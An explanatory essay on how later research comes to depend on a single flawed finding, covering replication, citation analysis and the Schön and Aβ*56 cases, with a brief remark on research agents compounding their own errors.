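# Research programs built on a single flawed finding

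## What does it mean for research to rest on one finding?

A foundational finding is a result that later studies use as a premise, material or method without establishing it again. Laboratories usually don't check the results, materials and methods they take from earlier papers, because checking everything would leave little time for new work. If a foundational finding is wrong, later researchers can work carefully and honestly and still reach unsupported conclusions, and some lines of research have continued this way for years.

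Over about a decade, scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to confirm published cancer findings before pursuing related drug research. They confirmed only 6 of 53 "landmark" studies, according to *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012). They had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, so the figure may overstate the failure rate for the field as a whole. Researchers had already published hundreds of papers expanding on some of the findings that failed, without trying to confirm or refute them. Some of the research had also led to clinical studies.

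The main cases are Jan Hendrik Schön's molecular transistors, the amyloid protein cluster Aβ*56 in Alzheimer's research, stem cells that supposedly rebuilt heart muscle, an electrical signal that physicists read as evidence of Majorana particles, and polywater, a supposed new form of water. In three other cases (the OPERA experiment's faster-than-light neutrinos, STAP stem cells and the claimed superconductor LK-99), scientists settled the matter within months.

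The question also matters for research agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of research (ideas, code, experiments, write-up) with little human intervention. An agent that treats its own earlier output as settled can build many steps on a mistake before a person looks at any of them. If it reruns an experiment with the same code and data, it may repeat the mistake.

### Replication, extension and retraction

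Dependent work means studies whose conclusions would lose support if the foundational finding were false. Those conclusions might still be true, but nobody would have shown that they are.

A direct replication repeats a study with the same method to see whether the same result appears. An extension study assumes the earlier result and tests a further consequence, application or variant of it. If a laboratory reports that a drug shrinks a certain tumour in mice, another laboratory that gives the same dose to the same strain of mice is doing a direct replication. One that combines the drug with radiotherapy is doing an extension study. If the combination does nothing, the researchers can blame the radiotherapy or the timing without questioning the original claim.

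In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) object to defining replication by its procedure. They count a study as a replication only if either outcome would bear on the earlier claim, so that a match raises confidence in it and a mismatch lowers it. If a mismatch would at most show a limit of the claim, they call the study a generalizability test. Their criterion is the better guide to what a study can establish, but it depends on what researchers expected beforehand, and they accept that not everyone will agree on which studies meet it. The procedural definition is cruder but easier to apply to the historical record, since it is usually possible to find out whether anyone repeated the experiment.

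A large literature can rest on a claim that nobody has tested. Nosek and Errington give the example of genes that researchers had linked to depression. More than 1,000 articles had investigated the genes' effects by the time a large-sample review of 18 such hypotheses found no support for any of them.

A single failed replication is ambiguous too, because it lowers confidence in a finding without settling whether it is false. The physiologist Otto Loewi showed that a nerve acts on the frog heart by releasing a chemical, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed. The season turned out to matter, since Loewi had used winter frogs and the hearts of summer frogs respond much less to the chemical.

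A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on retractions and milder options. A correction is enough for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines*. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes another option, the expression of concern, which editors can use when doubts are substantial and credible but they don't yet have the information to decide.

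Retraction is an imperfect sign of falsehood. Researchers abandon many refuted papers that journals never retract, and a retracted finding may still be correct. *Nature* published a paper on cell death in December 2012 and retracted it in February 2014, after several groups reported that they could not reproduce the findings. Yet van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, note that two later papers, by researchers with no part in the dispute, suggest the result was right.

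### Four ways to use an earlier result

A later paper can use an earlier result as a premise, use its material or method, be motivated by it, or merely mention it. If the result is false, a conclusion that uses it as a premise is unsupported unless there is other evidence for it. A conclusion that relies on a borrowed material or method is unsupported if the flaw affects the part the later paper used. If the earlier result was only a motivation or a mention, the flaw doesn't affect the later conclusion.

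Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, make much the same distinction. They call a citation "keystone" when it supports a statement that, if unreliable, would threaten the argument for a main finding. Citations that only explain the motivation for a study do not count.

Systematic reviews are the clearest example of research that uses earlier results as premises, because a reviewer combines several studies into one conclusion. If one of those studies is retracted, someone has to work out the conclusion again. Fu and Schneider give the example of a review of vitamin K for preventing fractures, which needed a correction after 3 of its 7 studies were retracted.

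Dependence on earlier papers for materials is easier to overlook. In one Alzheimer's experiment that Fu and Schneider examined, researchers bred a mouse to make human tau, a protein that forms clumps in the disease, only in the brain region where the disease starts. They relied on earlier papers for the two parent strains and for the antibody that confirmed where the protein was. If the antibody had bound to something else, they would have had no check that the mouse made tau only in that region, however well they ran the rest of the experiment.

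With a method, everything turns on which part the later authors used. Chemists often identify a new compound by calculating the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals that each candidate structure should produce, then picking the candidate that best fits the measured signals. In 2019 a group of chemists discovered that one script in a widely used protocol for these calculations gave different answers on different operating systems, because the systems sort files differently. They pointed to ten recent papers as affected. Fu and Schneider went through all ten and cleared six:

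- three cited the protocol only for a curve-fitting step, and the support for that step came from another paper in the protocol's bibliography
- two used a stage of the protocol that comes before the faulty script
- one mentioned the protocol in its introduction as an earlier success

The other four did use the calculations to support findings in their abstracts or conclusions. Whether those findings were affected depends on the operating system and on whether the chemists ran the supplied script, but the papers reported neither.

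Zheng, Fu and Schneider, in *How does a piece of unreliable code impact its citing publications?*, turned this kind of reading into a procedure for the 286 publications that cite the protocol. Under it, a publication is at risk only if its authors used the protocol to support their main contribution without showing that they knew about the fault. A non-expert can check both conditions from the text around the citation, once an expert has worked out which uses of the protocol matter.

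A false result can also lead researchers to study a question they would otherwise have left alone. Disproving that result does not make their measurements wrong, though they may have spent time and money on the wrong question.

A paper can cite a finding without depending on it, for example to criticize it, give background or pay homage to a pioneer. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article linking the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal later retracted for fraud, is an extreme case of citation by critics. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, found 1,153 works that cite it, and most of the citations were negative. Fu and Schneider counted 94 positive citations and think someone should check whether the arguments in those papers depend on the article.

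### Fabrication, selective analysis and artifacts

Fabrication means inventing data, or altering them so that they no longer match the measurements. Selective analysis means choosing, cutting or processing real data so that they support a conclusion the full data do not. An artifact is a real measurement caused by the apparatus, a contaminant or the analysis rather than the claimed effect.

Which check will work depends on whether the finding was fabricated or selectively analyzed. Raw data expose fabrication when the original records are missing or disagree with the published figures. They expose selective analysis when they contain runs that the authors left out. Begley and Ellis found selective analysis among the studies that Amgen could not reproduce. Some investigators said they had presented experiments that supported their hypothesis but did not reflect the entire data set. No guideline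 required them to report all of it. A fabricator can also invent raw files, so a complete set of records does not prove honesty, but it is much harder to fake than a graph.

Raw data are far less help against an artifact. The records can be complete, genuine and consistent with the published figures, and a second run on the same equipment will match them too. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too heavy, averaging a hundred readings only gives a more precise wrong answer. The NMR script behaved similarly. A chemist who reran it on the same computer would most likely have got the same number, and the problem showed only when somebody ran it on a different system.

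An honest laboratory that directly replicates a fabricated experiment should fail to find the effect, which is at least a warning. But if the original effect was an artifact of the apparatus, the more faithfully a laboratory copies that apparatus, the more likely it is to get the artifact too.

A research program is more secure when it rests on independent evidence, meaning that a flaw that would invalidate one piece would leave the others intact. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* explains that pooling estimates from the same method can remove some error but leaves the bias they share. Using different methods may not be enough either. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source in which some outcomes are misclassified, which can bias the results of several different methods in the same direction.

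### An example with six papers

Suppose six teams each publish one paper on arthritis, labeled A to F. Paper A incorrectly reports that protein P causes inflammation in the joints. Six citations link the papers: A → B, A → C, A → D, A → F, B → E and C → F. Each arrow runs from the earlier paper to the one that cites it.

| Paper | Conclusion | Use of earlier papers | If A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
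| A | Protein P causes joint inflammation | None | False |
| B | Drug R will reduce inflammation, because it blocks P | A as a premise | Falls |
| C | Levels of P in the blood rise with age | A as motivation | Stands |
| D | Drug S reduces inflammation | A as a premise in one argument; the team's own patient trial in another | Stands on the trial |
| E | A certain dose of drug R is best for arthritis | B as a premise | Falls |
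| F | A chart of normal P levels at each age | C as a premise; mentions A | Stands |

Paper D needs the most care because it has two arguments for its conclusion, and only one depends on A. Team D argued that drug S should work because it blocks P, and also ran a trial in which patients on the drug had less swelling than patients on a placebo. Without A, the team loses its explanation of why the drug works but still has the trial. In general, a conclusion stands as long as there is at least one argument for it whose premises all hold. If team D had measured swelling with the same faulty test that misled team A, the trial would not be independent evidence, and D's conclusion would lose its support too.

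Paper A has four citations, from B, C, D and F. If A is wrong, only the conclusions of B and E fail. The citation count therefore includes three papers whose conclusions still hold and misses E, which does not cite A. Tracing every chain of citations from A does find E, but it raises the total to five papers, including the same three whose conclusions hold.

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) points out that analysts tend to rely on raw citation counts, implicitly assuming that citations are similar in kind. Fu and Schneider estimated in 2020 that over 800,000 articles directly cite a retracted paper. Their estimate shows how many articles would need to be read, but it is little help in judging how many conclusions are in doubt.

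Van der Vet and Nijveen followed every chain of citations leading from the *Nature* paper on cell death and by March 2015 had a network of 1,626 papers. Only 57 cited it directly, including 28 reviews and 26 original research papers. The original research papers cited it 14 times in introductions, 17 times in discussion sections, 3 times in results and once in methods. This suggests that few of these researchers built an experiment on the finding, though some who cited it in a discussion section were using it as evidence.

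They also looked for papers like E, using a keyword search that found ten papers in the network that dealt with the same subject and cited the *Nature* paper only indirectly. None of the ten included the result. This is a single case, barely two years after publication, and a keyword search can miss relevant papers. But all but one of the reviews that cited the paper directly had summarised its main finding as fact, so the claim was well placed to spread.

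Citation reach, the share of a field's papers that cite a given paper or author, is therefore best read as an upper bound on dependence through direct citation. It leaves out papers like E and claims that researchers repeat without citing anyone. For example, Fu and Schneider mention a questionable statement about iron levels in Alzheimer's disease, for which 8 of 115 review papers gave no source.

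Undoing the effects of a false result means finding the later work that depended on it, then correcting, repeating or abandoning that work. Software can narrow the search. In *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of screening citing papers. They required first that a screen catch every affected paper, and only then that it clear all the unaffected ones. That seems right, since a false alarm takes someone an afternoon of reading, while a missed paper stays in the literature for others to build on.

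## How did Schön's fabricated results draw in other laboratories?

Between 1998 and 2002, Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist at Lucent Technologies' Bell Labs in New Jersey, reported that he had turned plastics and other carbon-based materials into fast transistors, lasers and superconductors. Physicists elsewhere spent about two years trying to reproduce his results before an investigating committee found, in September 2002, that he had manipulated and misrepresented his data.

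### What Schön reported

Organic semiconductors are carbon-based materials that conduct electricity, though usually badly. Mobility measures how easily charge moves through a material, and equals the charge's drift speed divided by the electric field pushing it. *Looking back on the Schön affair* (Natelson, 2018), a memoir by a physicist who worked at Bell Labs at the same time, reports that organic films in the late 1990s reached about 0.01 cm²/V·s at best, against roughly 1,000 for a silicon crystal. Bertram Batlogg, a senior Bell Labs physicist, had recruited the chemist Christian Kloc to grow purer organic crystals. Schön's job was to make devices from the crystals and measure them.

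*Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (Physics Today, 2002) describes Schön's main tool, the field-effect transistor. The experimenter covers a crystal with a thin insulating layer and puts a metal electrode, the gate, on top. A voltage on the gate draws opposite charge to the crystal's surface, which can then carry current. Physicists can therefore add charge to a material by raising the voltage instead of mixing in another chemical.

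The insulator limits how much charge the gate can draw. The maximum number of charges per unit area is n = κε₀E/e, where κ is the insulator's dielectric constant, ε₀ is the permittivity of free space, E is the strongest field the insulator can withstand and e is the electron's charge. For silicon dioxide, with κ = 3.9 and E of about 10⁹ volts per meter, Natelson gets about 2 × 10¹³ charges per square centimeter. Schön claimed more than ten times that with aluminum oxide. Since κ for aluminum oxide is only about 9, most of the increase had to come from a film that withstood a far stronger field than anyone had reported for the material.

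In February 2000 Schön reported a transistor made from crystals of pentacene, a small organic molecule, that could carry either positive or negative charge. Organic crystals that performed this well might compete with silicon in electronics. A few months later he reported the quantum Hall effect in pentacene. In this effect, resistance changes in exact steps, and physicists see it only when electrons move through a very clean layer in a strong magnetic field. Had the result been real, it would have given physicists a new family of materials for some of the most delicate experiments in the field.

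He also reported in 2000 that a gate voltage could turn C₆₀, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms, into a superconductor, which carries current without resistance. The claim was plausible because chemists had known since 1991 that C₆₀ superconducts when metals such as potassium add about three electrons per molecule. With a gate, though, physicists could look for superconductivity in one material after another without making a new compound each time. Schön soon claimed to have found it in several other organic crystals and, in March 2001, in polythiophene, a plastic that laboratories could buy.

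In late 2001 Schön and the chemist Zhenan Bao reported transistors in which the current crossed a layer one molecule thick, and then transistors that worked through single molecules. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and a working transistor that small would have been close to the smallest possible.

### Who tried to build on the claims?

Natelson had moved to Rice University in Texas by then and had stayed away from the earlier claims, because testing them required both Kloc's crystals and the aluminum oxide film. The polythiophene work did not need the crystals, so in May 2001 he wrote to Schön and Batlogg to ask how they made the film. Schön sent a friendly reply with detailed settings, which Natelson now believes were made up. Batlogg told him to wait for their own paper on the film, which they never published.

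Natelson and his new graduate student, Behrang Hamadani, spent that summer and fall making polythiophene transistors. The transistors' mobility varied over three orders of magnitude, apparently at random. In November Natelson applied to the US National Science Foundation for money to continue, but he and Hamadani never found superconductivity.

Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a gate to lower the resistance of a C₆₀ crystal from Bell Labs to a value consistent with a metal, but could not make it superconduct. Their insulating films withstood about 15 million volts per centimeter, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), while the reported superconductivity needed as much as 80 million. Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?* reports that John Singleton, an Oxford physicist,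 tried in vain to get one of the devices.

Theorists could use Schön's claims without building anything. *The Schön case* (Luwel, van Eck and van Leeuwen, 2018) examined how papers in Elsevier journals mentioned his work. Outside introductions, about one in five mentions of the retracted papers (33 of 171) treated them as valid support. Most of these were in theoretical papers whose models used values Schön claimed to have measured, such as the temperature at which a material became superconducting, and so depended directly on his claims. The number is small, but Elsevier journals account for less than a fifth of the citations to his retracted papers from 2000 and 2001.

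Most of the effort probably went into experiments, which citations measure poorly because a group that spent a year failing to make a device might have had nothing to publish. The usual estimate of how many laboratories were involved comes from the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich, who wrote a book about the case. *Lessons from Schon* (2009), an Institute of Physics announcement of extracts from the book, puts the number at "at least a dozen" and the waste at millions of dollars of US government research money. It also quotes Reich's reference to would-be replicators in "dozens of labs". Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) estimated 100 groups worldwide and tens of millions of dollars, without giving a source. None of these figures comes with a list of laboratories or grants, so a dozen is a reasonable minimum, and the true number could be several times higher.

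The harm to individuals is also hard to measure. Salon reported that some graduate students had based their doctoral research on Schön's experiments, and that some junior professors had tied their bids for tenure to them. But Natelson thinks Hamadani lost little time, because the two of them had to learn how organic transistors behave anyway, and that knowledge was useful whether or not polythiophene superconducts.

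### Why did the results stand for two years?

Other laboratories could not test Schön's most dramatic claims directly because they could not reach the charge densities he reported. His aluminum oxide film was one reason. He said he made it at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate, on a sputtering machine, which deposits thin films by knocking atoms off a solid target. But some of the effects he reported needed lower voltages, and by March 2002 nobody had reproduced those either.

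Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* recounts that other physicists took their own failures as evidence of the quality of Kloc's crystals, Schön's ingenuity and Batlogg's experience. Ramirez once said that Schön had "magic hands". Scientists often blame the person who fails to repeat a result, but here there was also some basis for doing so. *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (Goodstein, 2002) points out that results in this field depend heavily on the individual sample and on the skill and luck of whoever prepares it, so a failure with one sample proved nothing. When Natelson presented his variable transistors at a conference in March 2002, Batlogg encouraged him and told him he would get there soon.

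Schön's data also looked the way physicists expected. Luwel and colleagues describe his numbers as clever guesses that went a little beyond what anyone had measured, and some fitted existing theoretical models reasonably well. He also took advice, according to a story from Reich's book quoted in a reader's comment on Natelson's blog post *Looking back at the Schön scandal* (2018). Harold Hwang, who worked in the next laboratory, warned Schön that an apparent sign of superconductivity could be a short circuit. Schön asked what would convince him, then claimed to have done one of the experiments Hwang suggested, which led to another paper in *Science*. The theorist Peter Littlewood, who spent summers at Bell Labs, had seen the same thing happen and told Reich, "Then I realized, we all made it up."

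Richard Greene of the University of Maryland told Salon that physicists accepted Schön's work partly because it carried the names of Batlogg and Bell Labs. Both had strong reputations. Batlogg had worked on superconductivity for more than two decades, and he presented the results at major conferences. Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch superconductivity specialist, said a journal published one of Schön's papers despite his objections as a referee.

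Bell Labs was not checking the papers carefully enough to justify that trust. Normally a colleague outside the project read a draft before submission, as happened with Natelson's own papers. But the quantum Hall paper surprised Bell Labs' own experts on the effect, who first saw it in print. Schön had no technician, postdoc or students, yet Luwel and colleagues count 42 papers with his name on them in 2001, or about one every nine days. Managers were also worried about Lucent, which was splitting off parts of its business and whose share price had fallen by 2002 to about a fortieth of its peak.

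Managers heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001. Cherry Murray, who directed physical science research, later said they had attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. On that view, the discoveries could still be real. A former manager, commenting on Natelson's post, recalled that management told Schön to stop publishing for a while and that he mostly ignored it. The same person remembered that colleagues asked plenty of technical questions and each had a theory about which part of an experiment had gone wrong, but few said openly that he might have invented the data.

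### How the fraud came out

The single-molecule transistors made some physicists much more suspicious. Natelson could not see how anyone could build the device as described without a short circuit, or how the gate could control the current in that arrangement. The published curves also looked like those of an ordinary full-sized transistor, although the physics should have been completely different. In October 2001 he raised this with a respected Bell Labs theorist, who was not worried. Natelson came to speak of a "But he's a genius" phenomenon, in which people near Schön would concede that a particular point was unclear and go on believing the rest.

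In the spring of 2002, two physicists, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, came across duplicated data in Schön's work by accident. They were trying to patent a gentler way of making electrical contact with molecules, and were using his work as a comparison to show what was new in theirs. Researchers at Bell Labs alerted Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton University. Two of Schön's papers on molecular transistors, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, showed the same pattern of noise for two different materials.

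Noise is the random jitter in a measurement, and it should differ from one run to the next even on the same device. Schön said he had mixed up two figures and sent *Science* a correction. A mix-up could have explained one matching pair, but Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found matching noise in an earlier paper about pentacene. He and Sohn found more repeated curves, until six papers were under suspicion. In May they told the journals and Bell Labs.

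Bell Labs appointed a five-member committee led by Malcolm Beasley, a physicist at Stanford University. The committee started from allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors, and chose 24 allegations to examine in detail (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

There was little left to examine. Schön had not kept proper laboratory records, and he had deleted virtually all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. He had no working devices either: some had suffered damage during measurement or in transit, and he had thrown others away. The machine in Konstanz no longer made the remarkable film. The committee did have electronic drafts of many of the papers, though, and the numbers behind the graphs were still embedded in them. They found three kinds of problem, for which Physics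 Today gives these examples:

- **Substituted data.** In the polythiophene paper, the curves for the two highest charge densities were the same numbers multiplied by 3.96, apart from a single point.
- **Unrealistic precision.** An unpublished paper on the oxide film gave the fields at which samples broke down. The values fitted a bell curve so closely that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements, and theory predicted a different curve anyway.
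- **Contradictory physics.** In a paper on C₆₀, the resistance fell more sharply than it should in such a thin layer. Schön had drawn the upper part of the curve from a formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee.

The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Without data or devices, the members could not directly determine whether any of the claimed effects were real. Schön admitted mistakes but insisted that he had observed the effects (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*).

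Natelson and Hamadani had been working from the polythiophene paper. Natelson knew it well and had spent months failing to match it and looking for a mistake in his own samples. He was embarrassed that he had not noticed the copied curve.

Physicists disagree about how well science corrected itself. Goodstein thought the system had worked. Reich credits a few individuals who happened to notice an unlikely pattern, and the sequence of events supports Reich. Two years of failed attempts to reproduce the results had made people uneasy, but the investigation began only when somebody saw the duplicated graphs. If Schön had invented new noise for each graph, he might have gone undetected much longer.

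### Retractions and the co-authors

Journals retracted about 30 of Schön's papers, including eight in *Science* and seven in *Nature*. According to Luwel and colleagues, 17 contained manipulated data and the rest were based on those. The retractions took some negotiation because Bell Labs left the decision to the co-authors, and *Science* required every author to agree, as an editorial in the journal explained. Bell Labs also withdrew six US patent applications, and the University of Konstanz eventually revoked Schön's doctorate. The retracted papers were still cited about 50 times a year between 2004 and 2016. In the Elsevier journals, about three-quarters of the later mentions were in introductions, where authors usually cite earlier work as background.

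The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. They had supplied crystals and molecules, but none had witnessed any of the most significant results. The committee could find no accepted standard for deciding whether they should have, so it adopted its own working principles, under which a co-author's responsibility depends on expertise, seniority and involvement. Kloc, for instance, sent crystals to groups around the world and could hardly watch every measurement made on them. The committee judged that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but it did not settle one case.

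The committee's main concern was Batlogg. It accepted that he had acted properly once people brought him explicit concerns, but asked whether he should have insisted much sooner on stronger checks of such extraordinary results. Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida found it hard to understand why Batlogg had never gone to Konstanz to watch Schön work. Batlogg at first compared himself to a passenger in a car whose driver runs a red light. Sohn answered that Schön was the student driver and Batlogg had the license. Batlogg later acknowledged that a co-author has to make sure the data are valid, and said he had asked Schön for more data and details but that this had not been enough.

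Goodstein worried that collaborations would fall apart if everyone had to check everyone else's work, since scientists collaborate because they have different skills. That is a good argument against making each author answer for the whole paper, but a much weaker defense of Batlogg, who knew the field and could have asked to see one of the key measurements. Natelson says he would have been in the laboratory turning the knobs himself, more out of excitement than distrust.

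In the article *September 2002*, Garisto (2022) reports that the American Physical Society responded with guidelines on co-authors' responsibilities. Natelson is glad the guidelines exist but unsure they would have made a difference in this case. Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer records and post manuscripts internally for comment.

### What became of organic electronics?

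Organic electronics survived, partly because much of it had never depended on Schön. Before his first major papers, other researchers at Bell Labs, IBM, 3M, Xerox and several universities were already working on organic films and polymers. Organic light-emitting diodes have since transformed display screens. In 2003 the US Department of Energy set up a working group on using gates to control the flow of charge in new materials. Natelson says its unofficial purpose was to work out what real science there was to do after the scandal. The group's work led to a widely cited review article in 2006.

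Some of what Schön described turned out to be possible. Researchers have grown organic crystals in which mobility rises as the temperature falls, a sign that charge moves freely through the crystal rather than hopping from molecule to molecule. They have also used ionic liquids and gels in place of a solid insulator to reach charge densities like the ones he made up, and to induce superconductivity in copper oxides and some two-dimensional materials. As of 2018, nobody had found superconductivity or the quantum Hall effect in organic crystals like Kloc's. Natelson's group never got polythiophene to superconduct either, but it learned a good deal about how charge gets from a metal contact into an organic material.

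## How much Alzheimer's research depended on Aβ*56?

In 2006 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that a particular cluster of amyloid protein, which they named Aβ∗56 ("amyloid beta star 56"), causes memory loss in mice. Most of them agreed to retract the paper in 2024 because its figures showed signs of manipulation. Nearly 2,500 articles had cited it by then. Some scientists suspected it had misdirected Alzheimer's research for 16 years, while others said the field had hardly used it. The evidence mostly supports the second group, although they exaggerated how quickly researchers dropped the finding.

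### The amyloid hypothesis and the 2006 paper

Amyloid beta (Aβ) is a fragment of the amyloid precursor protein. It forms deposits called plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up sets off a chain of damage that ends in dementia. The strongest evidence is genetic. Ni and Hutchins (2025), in *Framework for assessing the risk to a field from fraudulent researchers*, point out that people with an extra copy of the gene for the precursor protein tend to develop the disease early, while a mutation that reduces Aβ production seems to protect against it.

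But plaques are a poor guide to how well a person can think, so many researchers came to suspect oligomers, small clusters of Aβ molecules that, unlike plaques, dissolve in water. Oligomers change size and shape so easily that isolating one kind is very hard, as the charity Cure Alzheimer's Fund explains in *The Controversy Regarding Altered Images In An Alzheimer's Disease Research Paper* (2022). According to Piller's *Blots on a field?* (2022), the *Science* article that later made the problems with Aβ∗56 public, the oligomer idea was popular by the early 2000s, but nobody had proved that any particular oligomer caused mental decline.

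In *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006), Sylvain Lesné, a young scientist in Karen Ashe's laboratory at Minnesota, claimed with Ashe and six other co-authors to have identified an Aβ cluster that harms memory. They studied mice that carry a human gene for the precursor of Aβ. The memory of these mice starts to decline at about six months of age, although they have not lost neurons and do not have abundant plaques until after 14 months. Lesné and his colleagues reported a cluster that appeared at about the time memory began to fail and weighed 56 kilodaltons, about as much as 12 Aβ molecules.

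To test whether Aβ*56 caused the memory loss or was only correlated with it, the researchers purified it from the brains of impaired mice and injected it into young rats. The rats had learned where to find a hidden platform in a maze, and after the injection they were much worse at remembering where it was.

An editorial in *Nature* called Aβ*56 "a star suspect", and Ashe won a major neuroscience prize less than two weeks after the paper's publication, partly for this work.

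### How the figures were misleading

Much of the evidence came from western blots. To make one, a researcher puts samples of brain extract side by side at one end of a gel and uses electricity to pull the proteins through it. The gel works like a sieve, so small proteins travel further than large ones. The researcher then adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest and makes it visible as a band. The position of a band shows roughly how heavy the protein is, and its darkness shows how much there is. If Aβ∗56 increases with age, the bands at 56 kilodaltons should be darker for older mice.

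Anyone with image software can copy or erase bands in a picture of a blot. Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, suspected that someone had copied bands in the 2006 paper. He took two sets of bands that looked too similar, matched their contrast, and overlaid them in different colors so that identical areas appeared yellow. Bands from separate proteins always look somewhat alike, but these had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the copied bands represented other proteins, but other changes could have made Aβ∗56 look more abundant than it was.

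Ashe responded by posting original versions of some of the images. These lacked the cut marks Schrag had seen in the published versions, which suggests the marks were harmless effects of image processing. But Schrag and Dennis Selkoe, a Harvard neurologist and leading advocate of the amyloid hypothesis, thought the originals were even more incriminating because they clearly showed that several bands were copies of neighboring ones.

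### From Schrag's complaint to Lesné's resignation

Schrag came across Lesné's work by accident. In 2021 a lawyer paid him $18,000 to examine research behind an unrelated Alzheimer's drug. The lawyer's clients were investors who would profit if the drugmaker's shares fell. That December Schrag was looking for similar cases on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out possible errors in papers, and found complaints about three papers with Lesné's name on them. He reported his concerns to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and to journals early in 2022, then took them to *Science*.

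Two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, largely supported Schrag's findings. Schrag and Bik identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, ten of them about Aβ*56. Schrag spot-checked papers that Ashe had published without Lesné and found nothing wrong. He avoided the word "fraud" because he had not seen the complete original images. He also had a possible financial interest, since he might receive a share of any grant money the government recovered.

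Ashe wrote on PubPeer in 2024 that several figures had clearly been manipulated. She said she had not known about the manipulation until 2022, and she took ultimate responsibility as senior author. She wanted to correct the paper, but *Nature* refused, so she agreed to a retraction. The *Retraction Note* (2024) lists splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and says the authors' records cannot verify the data. Lesné disagreed with the retraction, and one co-author did not reply to the editors.

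The University of Minnesota reviewed two images in the 2006 paper and closed that review "with no findings of research misconduct pertaining to these figures", according to its statement to *Nature*, quoted in the *Science* news story *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*. The statement did not mention several other questioned figures in the paper. Medical Xpress' *University of Minnesota retracts pioneering studies in stem cells, Alzheimer's disease* (2024) described the outcome more broadly, reporting that the university had completed its investigation of the paper without finding any evidence of misconduct. Bik asked how manipulating figures could not be misconduct, and argued that independent bodies should investigate such cases because universities have money and reputation at stake.

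Lesné resigned effective March 1, 2025. The university gave no reason, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025), but said it had recently told journals about "data integrity concerns" in four more of his papers and had recommended retraction where appropriate. All four papers were about molecules such as Aβ∗56.

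### Who tried to find Aβ∗56?

Many laboratories had looked for Aβ∗56 long before anyone questioned the images. After Piller's article appeared, researchers described their attempts in comments on *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, a report on Alzforum, a news site for the field. A group at the Uniformed Services University tried to reproduce the blots for about a year and gave up. Dominic Walsh of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston looked for Aβ∗56 in mouse and human brains. Ashe sent him detailed protocols and discussed them in conference calls, but he never found it and eventually dismissed it as an artifact.

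Cure Alzheimer's Fund also paid for a project to reproduce the 2006 results. The project failed, and the charity's scientific advisers decided that further work on Aβ∗56 was not worthwhile. That probably saved the charity money, but other funders and laboratories did not know about the failure.

Researchers published only a few of these failures. In two papers from 2008, Selkoe, Walsh and their colleagues reported that they could not find Aβ*56 in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. These papers were useful warnings but not direct replications, because the original claim was about mice. Researchers often leave failed replications unpublished, and Piller found that in this case some were also reluctant to contradict a famous scientist.

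People who heard the doubts about Aβ∗56 at conferences could avoid it, while everyone else had to rely on the published papers. A researcher at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf recalled that reviewers had repeatedly asked for proof that samples contained Aβ∗56, which the laboratory had never clearly detected. As late as 2020, the review *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers* treated Aβ∗56's toxicity to neurons as generally accepted.

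Some other groups did report finding Aβ∗56, in animals including beagles and in nasal fluid from people with Alzheimer's. But a band in the right place on a blot doesn't prove that the protein is Aβ∗56, as work by Ashe's own group showed. In 2013 the group reported Aβ∗56 in human spinal fluid, and Ashe said she was "very convinced" that the signal was Aβ, according to Landhuis in *Aβ∗56 Found in Human CSF, Correlates With Tau?*. In 2019 the group published evidence that fragments of the precursor protein might have produced those bands. Another of its papers that year described two other ways blots of brain tissue can show false bands.

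### Ashe's defense and the 2024 experiments

Ashe maintains that the image changes did not affect the paper's conclusions. In The Minnesota Daily's *UMN's Alzheimer's Ashe Research Lab post-fabrication claims*, she called the changes entirely unacceptable but said the altered bands had nothing to do with the experiment. She argued that her laboratory could not have repeated the results if those bands had mattered.

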